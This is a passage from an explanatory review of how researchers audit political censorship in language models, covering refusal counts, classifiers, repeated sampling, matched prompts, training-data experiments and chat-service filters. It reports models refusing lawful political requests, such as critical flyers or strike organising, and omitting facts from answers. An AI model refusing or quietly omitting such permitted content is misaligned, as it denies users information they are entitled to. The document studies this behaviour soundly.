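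Chinese models might also refuse more often because their companies have weaker technology or customers who want different things. Either should affect harmless questions too, but the Chinese models refused the 30 less-sensitive questions far less often than the sensitive ones, and the gap with foreign models narrowed. This is good evidence against a general lack of ability. The models could still have lacked information on particular subjects. Pan and Xu had checked that information on the less-sensitive topics was available in China, so the training data probably contained more about those topics than about dissidents. Missing data could itself result from censorship, but it would not show that a company had trained its model to refuse.

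The version of ChatGLM tested came out before China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less often than the later Chinese models. This suggests that regulation may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

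### The Oversight Board's 14,000 requests

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers more countries with fewer questions. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. Meta funds it through an independent trust and had no role in this research, which included one of Meta's models. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from six companies. It used seven prompts about ten jurisdictions, with four targets in each: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. It sent every request five times:

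10 models × 7 prompts × 10 jurisdictions × 4 targets × 5 repeats = 14,000 requests

Technical failures removed 476 of the 14,000 responses, leaving 13,524. The "restrictive" jurisdictions, meaning those that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, were Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The "permissive" ones were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

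| Request | Prompts | Refusals, permissive | Refusals, restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a critical protest flyer or limerick | 2 | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no political opinion | 3 | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence, or depict it in satire | 2 | 94% | 92% |

The main finding comes from two prompts and at most 4,000 of the requests. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

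The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16 percent of requests for critical material about permissive jurisdictions and 59 percent about restrictive ones. For Llama 4 Maverick the figures were 0 and 30 percent, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, but requests about it had the fifth highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above that of one restrictive jurisdiction. Local speech laws cannot explain this, and the models may also be reacting to how contentious a subject is internationally.

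In their answers to the opinion prompts, models were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions than in permissive ones. They mentioned risk in 57 percent of their explanations for this advice for restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 12 percent for permissive ones. A warning that protesters may go to prison can be sensible advice, so this result is weaker evidence of political filtering than the refusals to write a flyer.

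The Board sent all its requests in English from one Australian IP address, so the results do not show what a user in Thailand or Saudi Arabia would receive. It accessed the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off their additional content filters. This was reasonable for testing the underlying models, but it excluded some of the layers that people encounter in a chat product.

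The Board makes no finding about cause. Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that poor due diligence, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects. The models' own explanations don't establish the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Xi Jinping on the grounds that it could not criticise any political leader in this way, yet it wrote one against Donald Trump all five times. Controlled comparisons can provide better evidence of cause. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), for example, matches political requests with equally harmful non-political ones.

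### Facts missing from descriptions of political figures

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, looked for omissions as well as refusals. They analysed how 14 models and model configurations responded to "tell me about" requests for each of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Hard censorship, in their terms, covers refusals, error messages, and off-topic or placeholder replies. Soft censorship is when the model answers but leaves things out. Neither term implies intent, which they say is often impossible to assess.

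Refusals were divided into three types. An error refusal comes from the service instead of the model. A canned refusal is a fixed message given in reply to many different questions. Both types suggest a filter separate from the model. All other refusals count as generated and probably come from the model's training.

An omission is harder to measure because someone has to decide what the answer should have included. Noels and colleagues used agreement among the models as a substitute for a correct answer:

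1. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each description. It recorded whether the text said that the person had advanced or harmed particular human rights or UN development goals, or had committed or fought against particular international crimes.
2. If at least 80 percent of the models with a valid description made the same point about a person, the researchers treated it as something an answer should include.
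3. They counted soft censorship when a model left that point out.

Suppose 14 models describe a general and 12 mention war crimes. The method counts the other two as cases of soft censorship. But if three models leave the crimes out, only 11 of 14 (79 percent) mention them, and the method counts no omissions. It can therefore miss omissions that several models share.

This matters most for China, because models reached the 80 percent threshold on at least one crime for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures, too few for firm conclusions. Most of the models were Western, which may exaggerate omissions by the others. Models that write short answers also have less room for every expected fact.

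Baidu's Wenxiaoyan refused few questions about Chinese figures but often omitted expected facts about them. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about Russian-born figures. Google's Gemini, which is not from an authoritarian country, also had a high refusal rate with its default safety filters on. It refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

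### How researchers label refusals

Studies can collect too many answers to read easily (Noels and colleagues analysed 156,486), so researchers need an automatic way to recognise refusals. The simplest is to search for key phrases. Pan and Xu searched for six Chinese expressions, including "sorry" and "I cannot", and set a limit of 100 characters so that long answers containing an apology would not count as refusals. Their labels agreed with those of people and language models more than 90 percent of the time.

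Searching responses for key phrases takes little computation, and anyone can check how it works, but it misses refusals in less direct language. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses the list flagged, 93 percent were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals that people had identified. Phrase matching did better on the material in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where it agreed with people on 90.0 percent of responses, compared with 96.3 percent for a trained classifier.

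The Oversight Board checked its classifiers against human labels. Its staff first labelled 1,090 responses by hand and refined the instructions for each of the seven prompts until the classifiers almost always matched those labels. Two people then labelled each of 390 new responses without seeing the classifier's decision. The classifiers agreed with the final human labels on 380 responses. They missed five refusals and wrongly flagged five other answers, so the errors did not change the overall rate.

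Even with an accurate classifier, the measured refusal rate depends on what the researchers count as a refusal. The Board counted limericks that contained no criticism. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, applied a much narrower definition to DeepSeek's R1 model. They counted only error messages and blank replies as hard refusals and found them for 12 of 646 sensitive topics, or 1.9 percent. Pan and Xu's figure for DeepSeek was about 36 percent. Because the definitions and the questions both differed, the gap between these two figures is not evidence that DeepSeek's behaviour changed.

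Qiu and colleagues also found 72 topics on which the model used at least one of the topic's key terms in its visible reasoning but none in its final answer. A search for apologies would miss these answers.

Partial and evasive answers cause the most disagreement over labels. SpeechMap, a project that tests whether models will write contentious political texts, replaced the language model that labels the answers. About 31,000 of 569,000 labels changed, nearly all into or out of the "evasive" category. The overall average hardly changed, but one model's score rose by more than 10 percentage points and another's fell by 8. A project that changes its classifier therefore has to relabel its old answers before comparing them with new ones.

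Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, scored refusals and state-aligned framing separately to find fluent answers that repeat a government's position. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that can interpret images, refusals fell while the framing became more common. They used two AI judges and compared the labels with those of three human experts on 200 responses, finding 89 percent agreement. Such checks are necessary because AI judges can overreport filtering. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did.

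Auditors also need to check failed requests before discarding them. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) reports only 95 errors in 37,500 queries, but 67 of them concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and all 67 came from two models by the French company Mistral. The cause is unknown. The Oversight Board checked its 476 failures for a similar pattern and found none.

### Why one answer per question is too few

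Because refusals are partly random, a single answer to each question can mislead. In the Oversight Board's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer criticising President Erdoğan of Turkey, and two of five for one criticising Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister of Japan. Suppose its true refusal rates are 80 and 40 percent, and an auditor asks about each leader only once:

| Result | Calculation | Chance |
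|---|---|---|
| Refuses for Erdoğan only | 0.8 × 0.6 | 48% |
| Same result for both | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 | 44% |
| Refuses for Ishiba only | 0.2 × 0.4 | 8% |

More than half the time, the auditor would either see no difference or see it reversed. With five answers for each leader, the chance of counting more refusals for Erdoğan rises to about 86 percent. Even five answers can miss refusals, since a model that refuses a question one time in five has a 33 percent chance of answering it all five times.

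In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured this variation by running 876 harmful requests 20 times each on four small models. He varied the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of requests. At temperature 1.0, which the Oversight Board also used, a single answer from one Llama model matched the usual result 90 percent of the time, and three answers raised this to about 95 percent. Political questions on larger models may be more or less stable, so auditors should run a small trial before deciding how many repeats they need.

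Noels and colleagues' total comes to exactly one answer per person for each of 66 combinations of model and language. That is enough to compare averages over thousands of people, but it is weak evidence about any one politician, because a fact missing from the model's only answer might have appeared in a second.

Repeating questions also cannot make up for asking too few different ones. Frank first compared models on eight questions sensitive in China and eight matched questions about other countries. Moonshot's Kimi K2 censored the Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often, but the gap fell to 9 points with 32 questions of each kind. Baidu's ERNIE appeared to favour Chinese subjects by 50 points on the shorter list, but censored them 74 points more often on the longer one.

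### Who chose the questions

| List | How the items were chosen | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen Lab website lists | Contributors with local knowledge | Sites that contributors overlook |
| Pan and Xu | Past censorship and Human Rights Watch reports | Recent events, and politics outside China |
| Qiu and colleagues | An archive of articles censored in China | Censored subjects missing from the archive |
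| Noels and colleagues | People with Wikipedia articles in all six UN languages, among other criteria | Local activists and officials |
| Oversight Board | Countries at opposite ends of a legal scale | Countries in between, and opposition figures |

Pan and Xu, and Qiu and colleagues, mostly started from material that China had already censored, whereas the Citizen Lab's contributors mostly add websites that are still accessible. Starting from censored material is an efficient way to find filtering, and blocked Wikipedia pages are a useful link between research on networks and research on models. But this approach makes it easy to miss new kinds of filtering.

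A refusal rate depends heavily on the mix of questions. A model that refuses half of all sensitive questions and 5 percent of less-sensitive ones would refuse about 41 percent of Pan and Xu's list, which has 115 sensitive questions and 30 less-sensitive ones. The same model would refuse 27.5 percent of a list with equal numbers of each, and neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user would get a refusal.

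The choice of which country to ask about also limits the findings. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, scores models by how often their answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese and 7 percent in English. This test can't detect answers that favour Washington. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, used a broader list of 64 lawful but controversial requests on subjects such as elections and human rights. Across eight models, it found fewer refusals than a similar exercise did in 2024, although Alibaba's model remained unusually restrictive.

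Question lists that cover only China can miss filtering by Chinese models. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messages in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some refusals are almost impossible to predict. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

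The wording of a question matters as well as its subject. Pan and Xu note that a model might respond differently to Ai Weiwei the "artist" and Ai Weiwei the "pro-democracy activist". A website only has to be on a test list to be tested, but a list of questions can include a political subject and still miss the filter because of how the question is worded. Auditors therefore need to word each question in several ways and collect several answers to each wording.

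Companies sometimes respond to public lists of questions. After SpeechMap exposed a rise in refusals by xAI's models, the company improved them, and one version's score rose from 77.9 to 97.9 percent. SpeechMap considers this a success, and it may well be. To find out whether the model has become more open in general, auditors would need a second, unpublished set of questions.

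## Controlled comparisons that test for a political motive

Hyperquack detects web filtering by changing only the name of a website in a request. Auditors can test a language model in a similar way, using two versions of a request that differ only in their politics. This rules out some explanations that a count of refusals leaves open. For example, a model that is cautious about everything should refuse both versions equally often.

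Controlled comparisons can support claims about effect, cause or intent. A claim about effect, the weakest of the three, is that the answers change with the political content of the question. A claim about cause identifies the layer that produces the change, such as the training data or an input filter. A claim about intent is that someone wanted the change. The term "political filtering" implies a motive, so an auditor who has shown only an effect should not use it yet.

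### The same request in three places

The closest equivalent of the network test comes from *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. The researchers wrote requests from an ordinary citizen who wants help with lawful, non-violent activity. In one of them, the citizen wants to organise a strike in two cities against a new minimum-wage policy. It has three versions:

| Version | Cities | Whose policy the strikers oppose |
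|---|---|---|
| China | Guangzhou and Wuhan | The Chinese government's |
| Foreign democracy | Lyon and Marseille | The French government's |
| Invented places | Riverton and Oakvale | The government's |

The rest of the wording is identical. If a model refuses only the Chinese version, neither the word "strike" nor a general reluctance to help organisers can explain the refusal. The invented places test whether naming a real city matters, although some names in the full set, such as Springfield and Georgetown, belong to real towns.

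The researchers also varied the citizen's attitude to the policy (support or opposition) and the activity. In half of the requests the citizen recruits other people, and in the other half the citizen researches and writes something alone. With 18 topics, this makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 18 = 216 political prompts. Another 12 prompts concern apolitical activities such as a book drive for a library. Ten models answered each prompt once in English, with these refusal rates for the political prompts:

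| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small models with downloadable weights | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

All four Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies ranged from 38 percentage points for ByteDance's Doubao to 79 for DeepSeek. Doubao's gap was the smallest because it also refused 61 percent of the foreign requests. When asked to help with a petition, Kimi wrote an organising plan for a Canadian city but directed users to official channels for Chinese cities. AI reviewers labelled most of the responses. Human coders checked a sample of 480 and found a similar gap, with refusal rates of 77.3 percent for China and 21.6 percent for the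 foreign democracies.

This is strong evidence of an effect, but the American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, which complicates any claim about motive. One possible reason is that someone who organises a strike in Guangzhou risks much more than someone who does so in Lyon, and a model might refuse in order to protect the user. But this does not explain all the refusals. Across the three settings, the Chinese models refused 23.6 percent of requests to research and write alone in support of a government policy, which carries little risk anywhere.

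### Organising and criticism

The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests to organise people and 32.6 percent of requests to work alone, a difference of 27 points. They refused requests opposing the government only 15 points more often than requests supporting it. The models refused to help government supporters organise (53.7 percent) more often than they refused to help a lone critic (41.7 percent). King, Pan and Roberts found a similar pattern on Chinese social media in 2013, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

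A model might also refuse requests about organising of any kind, which is why the researchers included the apolitical prompts. Organising raised refusals of these by 8 points, leaving about 19 points that seem specific to politics. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on 12 apolitical prompts and four models. It is statistically significant when the researchers allow for variation between topics (p = 0.037), but not when they allow for variation between models (p = 0.26). The effect also varied widely between models. Organising raised Doubao's refusal rate by 49 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 2.

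Another weakness of the apolitical prompts is that each activity appears in only one setting, so the book drive always takes place in Guangzhou and Wuhan. This would be easy to fix by also asking for the same book drive in Lyon, which would show whether Chinese city names make a model more likely to refuse a harmless request.

Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the refusals. The researchers asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. In 95 percent of cases, three of the models correctly recognised that political criticism by one person was not organising. Doubao refused even to classify requests involving political organising in China 61 of 72 times, but it never refused to classify apolitical ones.

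Repeating the experiment in Chinese left the effect of organising at about 29 points but reduced the gap between China and foreign countries from 62 points to 18. In Chinese, 23 percent of the answers gave only partial or heavily qualified help, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting those answers as failures to help widens the Chinese-language gap to 32 points. An English-language audit would therefore have poorly represented what Chinese speakers receive, as would a Chinese-language audit that counted only refusals.

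### Totals by developer's country

The same researchers also tested whether Chinese models were especially likely to refuse harmful requests that were political. They compared 58 political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The political requests sought help with abuses such as rigging elections, so refusing them would normally be good safety practice.

| Models | Political | Non-political | Difference |
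|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 88.8% | 100.0% | −11.2 |
| Four American models | 64.7% | 94.3% | −29.6 |

Subtracting one difference from the other gives 18.4 points, but this is weak evidence of a specifically political tendency in Chinese models. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, about a quarter produce a difference at least as large. The result also depends heavily on two permissive American models. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only 20.7 percent of the political requests, and GPT-4o refused 60.3 percent. Without these two, the figure falls to −0.9 points.

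The researchers warn that such totals depend on which models an auditor includes. Comparisons within one model avoid this problem, because each model serves as its own control.

### Removing politics from the prompt

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the politics from a prompt instead of setting the prompt in another country. Their dataset, Politically Sensitive Prompts (PSP), contains 3,600 prompts. Half come from tweets that the platform removed or withheld in five countries. The other half come from questions sensitive in China that a language model rewrote to fit six countries.

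In the first experiment, GPT-4o extracted the topics from each prompt and inserted them into a fixed question about whether the model being tested could answer questions on those topics. Refusal rates fell in all seven models tested, including from 37 to 7 percent for GPT-4o, from 32 to 1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 26 to 12 percent for a smaller version of DeepSeek R1. The researchers counted the remaining refusals as censorship because the new questions contained no harmful requests.

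The two sets of prompts do not match well. A question about Tibetan independence is still political after this treatment, but the original request is gone. Asking a model whether it can discuss a subject is also an easier task than asking it to discuss the subject. The results are hard to interpret too, because the paper elsewhere treats a fall in refusals as the sign of censorship, so both the refusals that disappear and those that remain could count as evidence. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B is particularly weak. Its refusal rate fell from 63 to 27 percent, but that rate excludes the 87 percent of its new responses that were irrelevant or nonsensical.

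In the second experiment, they kept the prompts the same and altered two small models, mathematically erasing the information inside each model that distinguishes political prompts from other prompts on taboo subjects. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 63 to 15 percent, and OLMo 7B's from 21 to 9 percent. Using the same prompts makes this a closer match in principle, but the same treatment made LlamaGuard 3, a model that screens text for safety, stop working entirely. Some of the fall in refusals might therefore come from general damage to the models. Erasing an unrelated concept for comparison would help show how much.

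### A baseline of 20 topics

Qiu and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1's responses to their 646 topics from censored articles with its responses to 20 baseline topics unrelated to China. These include the September 11 attacks, the US Capitol riot, internet censorship in Iran and the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. R1 gave a relevant answer on all 20, which suggests that violence or political controversy alone does not make it withhold information.

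The sensitive and baseline prompts are still only loosely matched. The sensitive prompts asked R1 to comment on a social issue "in China", and the baseline prompts did not mention a country, so the topic, the country and the wording all changed together.

Twenty baseline topics are also too few for this comparison. R1 gave answers without any of the topic's key terms for about 11 percent of the sensitive topics. If it did so equally often for baseline topics, the chance of finding no such answer among 20 would be 0.89²⁰, or about 10 percent. The researchers' other measure is more convincing. They calculated how many of the key terms in R1's visible reasoning also appeared in its answer, and baseline topics scored significantly higher.

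Some of the 646 topics provide a better comparison than the official baseline. R1 showed no detectable censorship on the 22 science and technology topics or the 15 environmental and rural ones. Those prompts also mentioned China, so mentioning China was not enough to trigger censorship. A future audit could add ordinary Chinese topics that nobody has censored, worded exactly like the sensitive ones.

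### Simplified and traditional Chinese

People in mainland China mostly write in simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, used this difference to look for traces of censorship in training data. They wrote each question in both scripts, with the same words and grammar, and sent each one ten times to seven Western models. The topics included 582 censored keywords, 500 dissidents and, as a control, 491 random nouns.

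For example, when asked about the Uyghurs in simplified Chinese characters, ChatGPT mentioned some "tense relations" with Han people, but when asked in traditional characters, it described surveillance, forced assimilation and large-scale camps.

To compare thousands of answers, the researchers trained a classifier on articles from Baidu Baike, a censored encyclopedia, and Chinese Wikipedia. It sorted unseen encyclopedia articles almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 91 percent on news. It correctly labelled 93 percent of articles from Chinese state media but wrongly labelled 263 of 2,032 articles (13 percent) from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as censored. Such errors matter less in a comparison of two scripts, as long as the error rate is the same in both.

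With Chinese prompts on sensitive subjects, the classifier labelled significantly more simplified than traditional answers as censored for GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2. But Llama also showed a significant difference on the random nouns, so something other than censorship may explain its result. For the two Claude models, the classifier labelled a substantial share of traditional answers as censored and almost no simplified ones.

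Refusals are even harder to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias. Across all the models, there were more refusals in traditional characters (9,835) than in simplified characters (7,850), but if censored training data caused refusals, we would expect more in simplified characters. The study is good evidence that the script affects answers, but weaker evidence that censorship is the reason. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that cultural differences and the amount of text available in each script could also contribute. A better test would measure whether the gap on sensitive subjects is larger than the gap on nouns, instead of checking each gap for significance separately.

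### From effect to cause

To show that training data causes a difference, researchers have to change the data. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this in one of the six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026.

The researchers first searched a large public collection of training text for passages that matched Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning news that the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language portion. The share was much higher in documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, reaching 24 percent for one search term. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would not remove most of this material. Commercial models could also complete some distinctive phrases from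 state-coordinated media, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

The researchers then gave Llama 2, which had seen relatively little Chinese text, additional training on one of three sets of documents:

- news scripted by the Chinese government
- other state-controlled news with matching topics and dates
- a random sample of Chinese web text without the state-coordinated material

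All three made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. The matched news serves as a control, showing that coverage of the same events does not fully account for the change.

This experiment provides causal evidence for one small model. To look for the same effect in commercial models, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. The researchers also found that, across 37 countries, models tended to describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom.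 These results fit the training-data explanation, but testing it directly would require retraining a commercial model without state media, which nobody outside the companies can do.

Downloadable weights allow a different kind of causal test. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to find features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) present in only one model. They found one in Qwen that they labelled "CCP alignment". Strengthening or weakening it changed how much Qwen censored its answers on sensitive Chinese subjects. No outside filter was involved, so the cause was in the weights. They also found an "American exceptionalism" feature in Llama, so the method can detect political tendencies in models from more than one country.

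Finding the cause in the weights does not show which stage of training produced it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a reference model to imitate another model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts where the two still differed. Qwen2.5 and its reference model differed on subjects sensitive in China, in a way consistent with the behaviour having been introduced in the later stages of training. The researchers do not claim that anyone installed it deliberately.

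*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot observe where a model's own behaviour ends and external filtering begins if its weights are not downloadable. Error messages can sometimes help distinguish the two. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan, Qwen3 Max returned an HTTP error to some sensitive prompts, which points to a filter on the server. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* counts such blocks together with the model's own refusals, so the large country effect it reports could come from either.

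### Evidence of intent

A model can show a clear political effect by accident. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek R1 to remove its Chinese censorship and released the result as R1 1776. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a compressed version, which stores the weights less precisely, again refused questions sensitive in China. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had deployed the compressed version. An outside auditor who found the refusals could have accused the company of censoring for Beijing, when it had tried to remove the censorship.

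A company can also inherit filtering from someone else's model. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that R1's censorship carries over, though imperfectly, to models trained on its output. Similarly, China's government intended to influence its state newspapers, but Waight and colleagues believe that its influence on language models built abroad has so far been indirect and unintentional.

Intent is more plausible for Chinese services because the law requires them to block certain political content, but this duty does not explain every refusal. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* leaves open three explanations for why the Chinese models refuse so broadly: companies may be overcautious because the rules are unclear, the effects of safety training may have spread to political subjects, or the training data may be skewed. Only the first involves a deliberate response to the state, and prompts alone cannot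 distinguish between them.

To establish intent, an auditor needs evidence from inside the company or the government, such as:

- instructions to the people or models that rate answers, if they say how to treat a political subject
- training examples written to produce a particular refusal or account of events
- system prompts and keyword lists, with a record of who changed them and why
- a regulator's order and the company's reply
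- test results showing that managers knew about an effect and chose to keep it
- testimony from employees who worked on the model

Documentary evidence of a political motive varies in strength. A keyword list shows that someone chose the words, but the company may have bought the list from a supplier. An order from a regulator shows what the state wanted, but the auditor still has to connect it to a change in the model. Dated records are especially useful because the auditor can then use matched prompts to test whether the model's answers changed soon after the order.

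Public admissions can help too. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic. Such an admission establishes a cause more firmly than outside testing could, but it does not by itself show who wanted the result. A company also has reason to describe a deliberate change as a mistake.

Auditors can create some of this evidence by sending the company their matched prompts and results before publication and recording its reply. If the company confirms the effect and decides to leave it in place, it has at least accepted the effect, even if it began by accident.

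## Tests of the chat services that people use

Pan and Xu, the Oversight Board, and Qiu and colleagues all questioned models through APIs or cloud services. Most people use a website or an app, which may have filters, web search and a memory of earlier chats that the API lacks.

### Layers that an API test misses

Microsoft's Copilot chatbot had an extra layer of this kind in 2024. For *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) sent its web version 100 questions that citizens might ask about that year's European and US elections, twice each in ten languages. On the European election, Copilot refused 93 percent of the questions in English but only 23 percent in Greek. When it refused, it gave a fixed message, and the page's code suggested that Microsoft had added a separate blocking layer in May 2024, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

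Stanusch and colleagues consider such blocking a reasonable protection against false election information, and they criticise Microsoft for applying it unevenly. An auditor concerned with access to information would count the same messages as refusals to answer ordinary political questions, and the refusal rate is not enough to decide which description is fairer.

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the chat window and the API. According to Lantern's summary, an AI judge found moderation in 18 percent of the chat window's responses, compared with 9 percent for Gemini's API and 13 percent for ChatGPT's. The size of the gap depended heavily on the judge. For ChatGPT, the chat window was 1.4 times as restrictive as the API when GPT-4o judged the responses and 15.6 times as restrictive when Claude did. The finding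 that the chat window is more restrictive is therefore more believable than any particular figure.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tried to close the gap between the API and the chat window by adjusting the API's settings for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent identical prompts through both within seconds, so an update was unlikely to explain a difference. The prompts tested reasoning, knowledge, social bias and flattery rather than politics. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, although the chat window did better on some tests.

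The researchers then added publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests. For the five systems they could test this way, the average absolute gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature and the amount of reasoning did not reliably narrow the gap either. But the companies may have been running slightly different models in the API and the chat services, which outsiders cannot check.

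Testing a copy of the product has the same weakness. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) discusses copying Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot that uses a calculator for arithmetic. The copy would lack the calculator, so its arithmetic mistakes would not be evidence about the original. A copy of a political chatbot could likewise lack the original's keyword filter. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) approximates ChatGPT by combining OpenAI's models with its separate moderation service, a combination that may not match what the website does.

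Search results can differ too. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that chat windows and APIs displayed different websites as sources. If the same happens with political questions, an API test would miss filtering in the search layer.

An API does not necessarily give access to the model alone either. When DeepSeek's API blocked a question from Qiu and colleagues, it returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter on the company's servers.

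### From TOM-Skype to WeChat

Chinese messaging apps posed similar difficulties, but TOM-Skype was easier to study because the program on the user's computer did the filtering. It contained an encrypted list of keywords and downloaded newer lists from the company. In 2011, Knockel, Crandall and Saia decrypted the lists in several versions of the program (*Three Researchers, Five Conjectures*). One downloaded list had 442 entries, which they could read in full instead of guessing which words to test.

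They also found that the newest version had a second list, with 158 entries, that triggered surveillance but no censorship. Most of the entries concerned demolitions in Beijing. When an incoming message contained one of them, the program delivered the message as usual but reported it to a server, so no test of blocked messages could have revealed the list. Older versions had also sent the company the username attached to each censored message.

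WeChat filters messages on its own servers, so researchers cannot extract a keyword list from the app. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) instead tested 26,821 keywords that other Chinese apps had blocked. The researchers registered two accounts with mainland Chinese phone numbers, one with a Canadian number and one with an American number, and sent messages between them. WeChat did not notify the sender or the receiver when it dropped a message, so the researchers had to compare the two users' screens to detect a block.

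WeChat's blocking also depended on the type of conversation. In one-to-one chats in June 2016, it blocked only the simplified and traditional forms of "Falun Gong", and by August it had stopped blocking those. It blocked much more in group chats, which reach more people. It blocked one message that mentioned 4 June, students and democracy movements, but delivered each term when the researchers sent it separately.

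A chat service also filters on its own servers, so auditors again have to guess what to test. They will miss any filtering that their questions don't trigger.

### Five Chinese services, on screen and in the traffic

Ablove and colleagues looked at both ends of the conversation in five Chinese chat services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions and put each into English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they asked every service all 240 versions five times, with web search available:

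5 services × 240 questions × 5 runs = 6,000 requests

A program opened a new chat on the website for each question, typed the question at a realistic speed, and saved the answer shown on the screen. The researchers also decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser, which let them compare what the service sent with what it displayed.

In one test, researchers asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?" The screen showed an error message that first reported a connection problem and then warned that the output might contain "inappropriate content". An auditor who read only the first line would have recorded a technical fault. But the network traffic contained a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, which shows that an output filter had removed the answer from the screen.

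This table gives the number of questions that each service blocked in at least one of the five runs, and the stage at which it blocked most often:

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified (of 80) | Traditional (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Output |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Output |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Output |
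| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Input |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Input |

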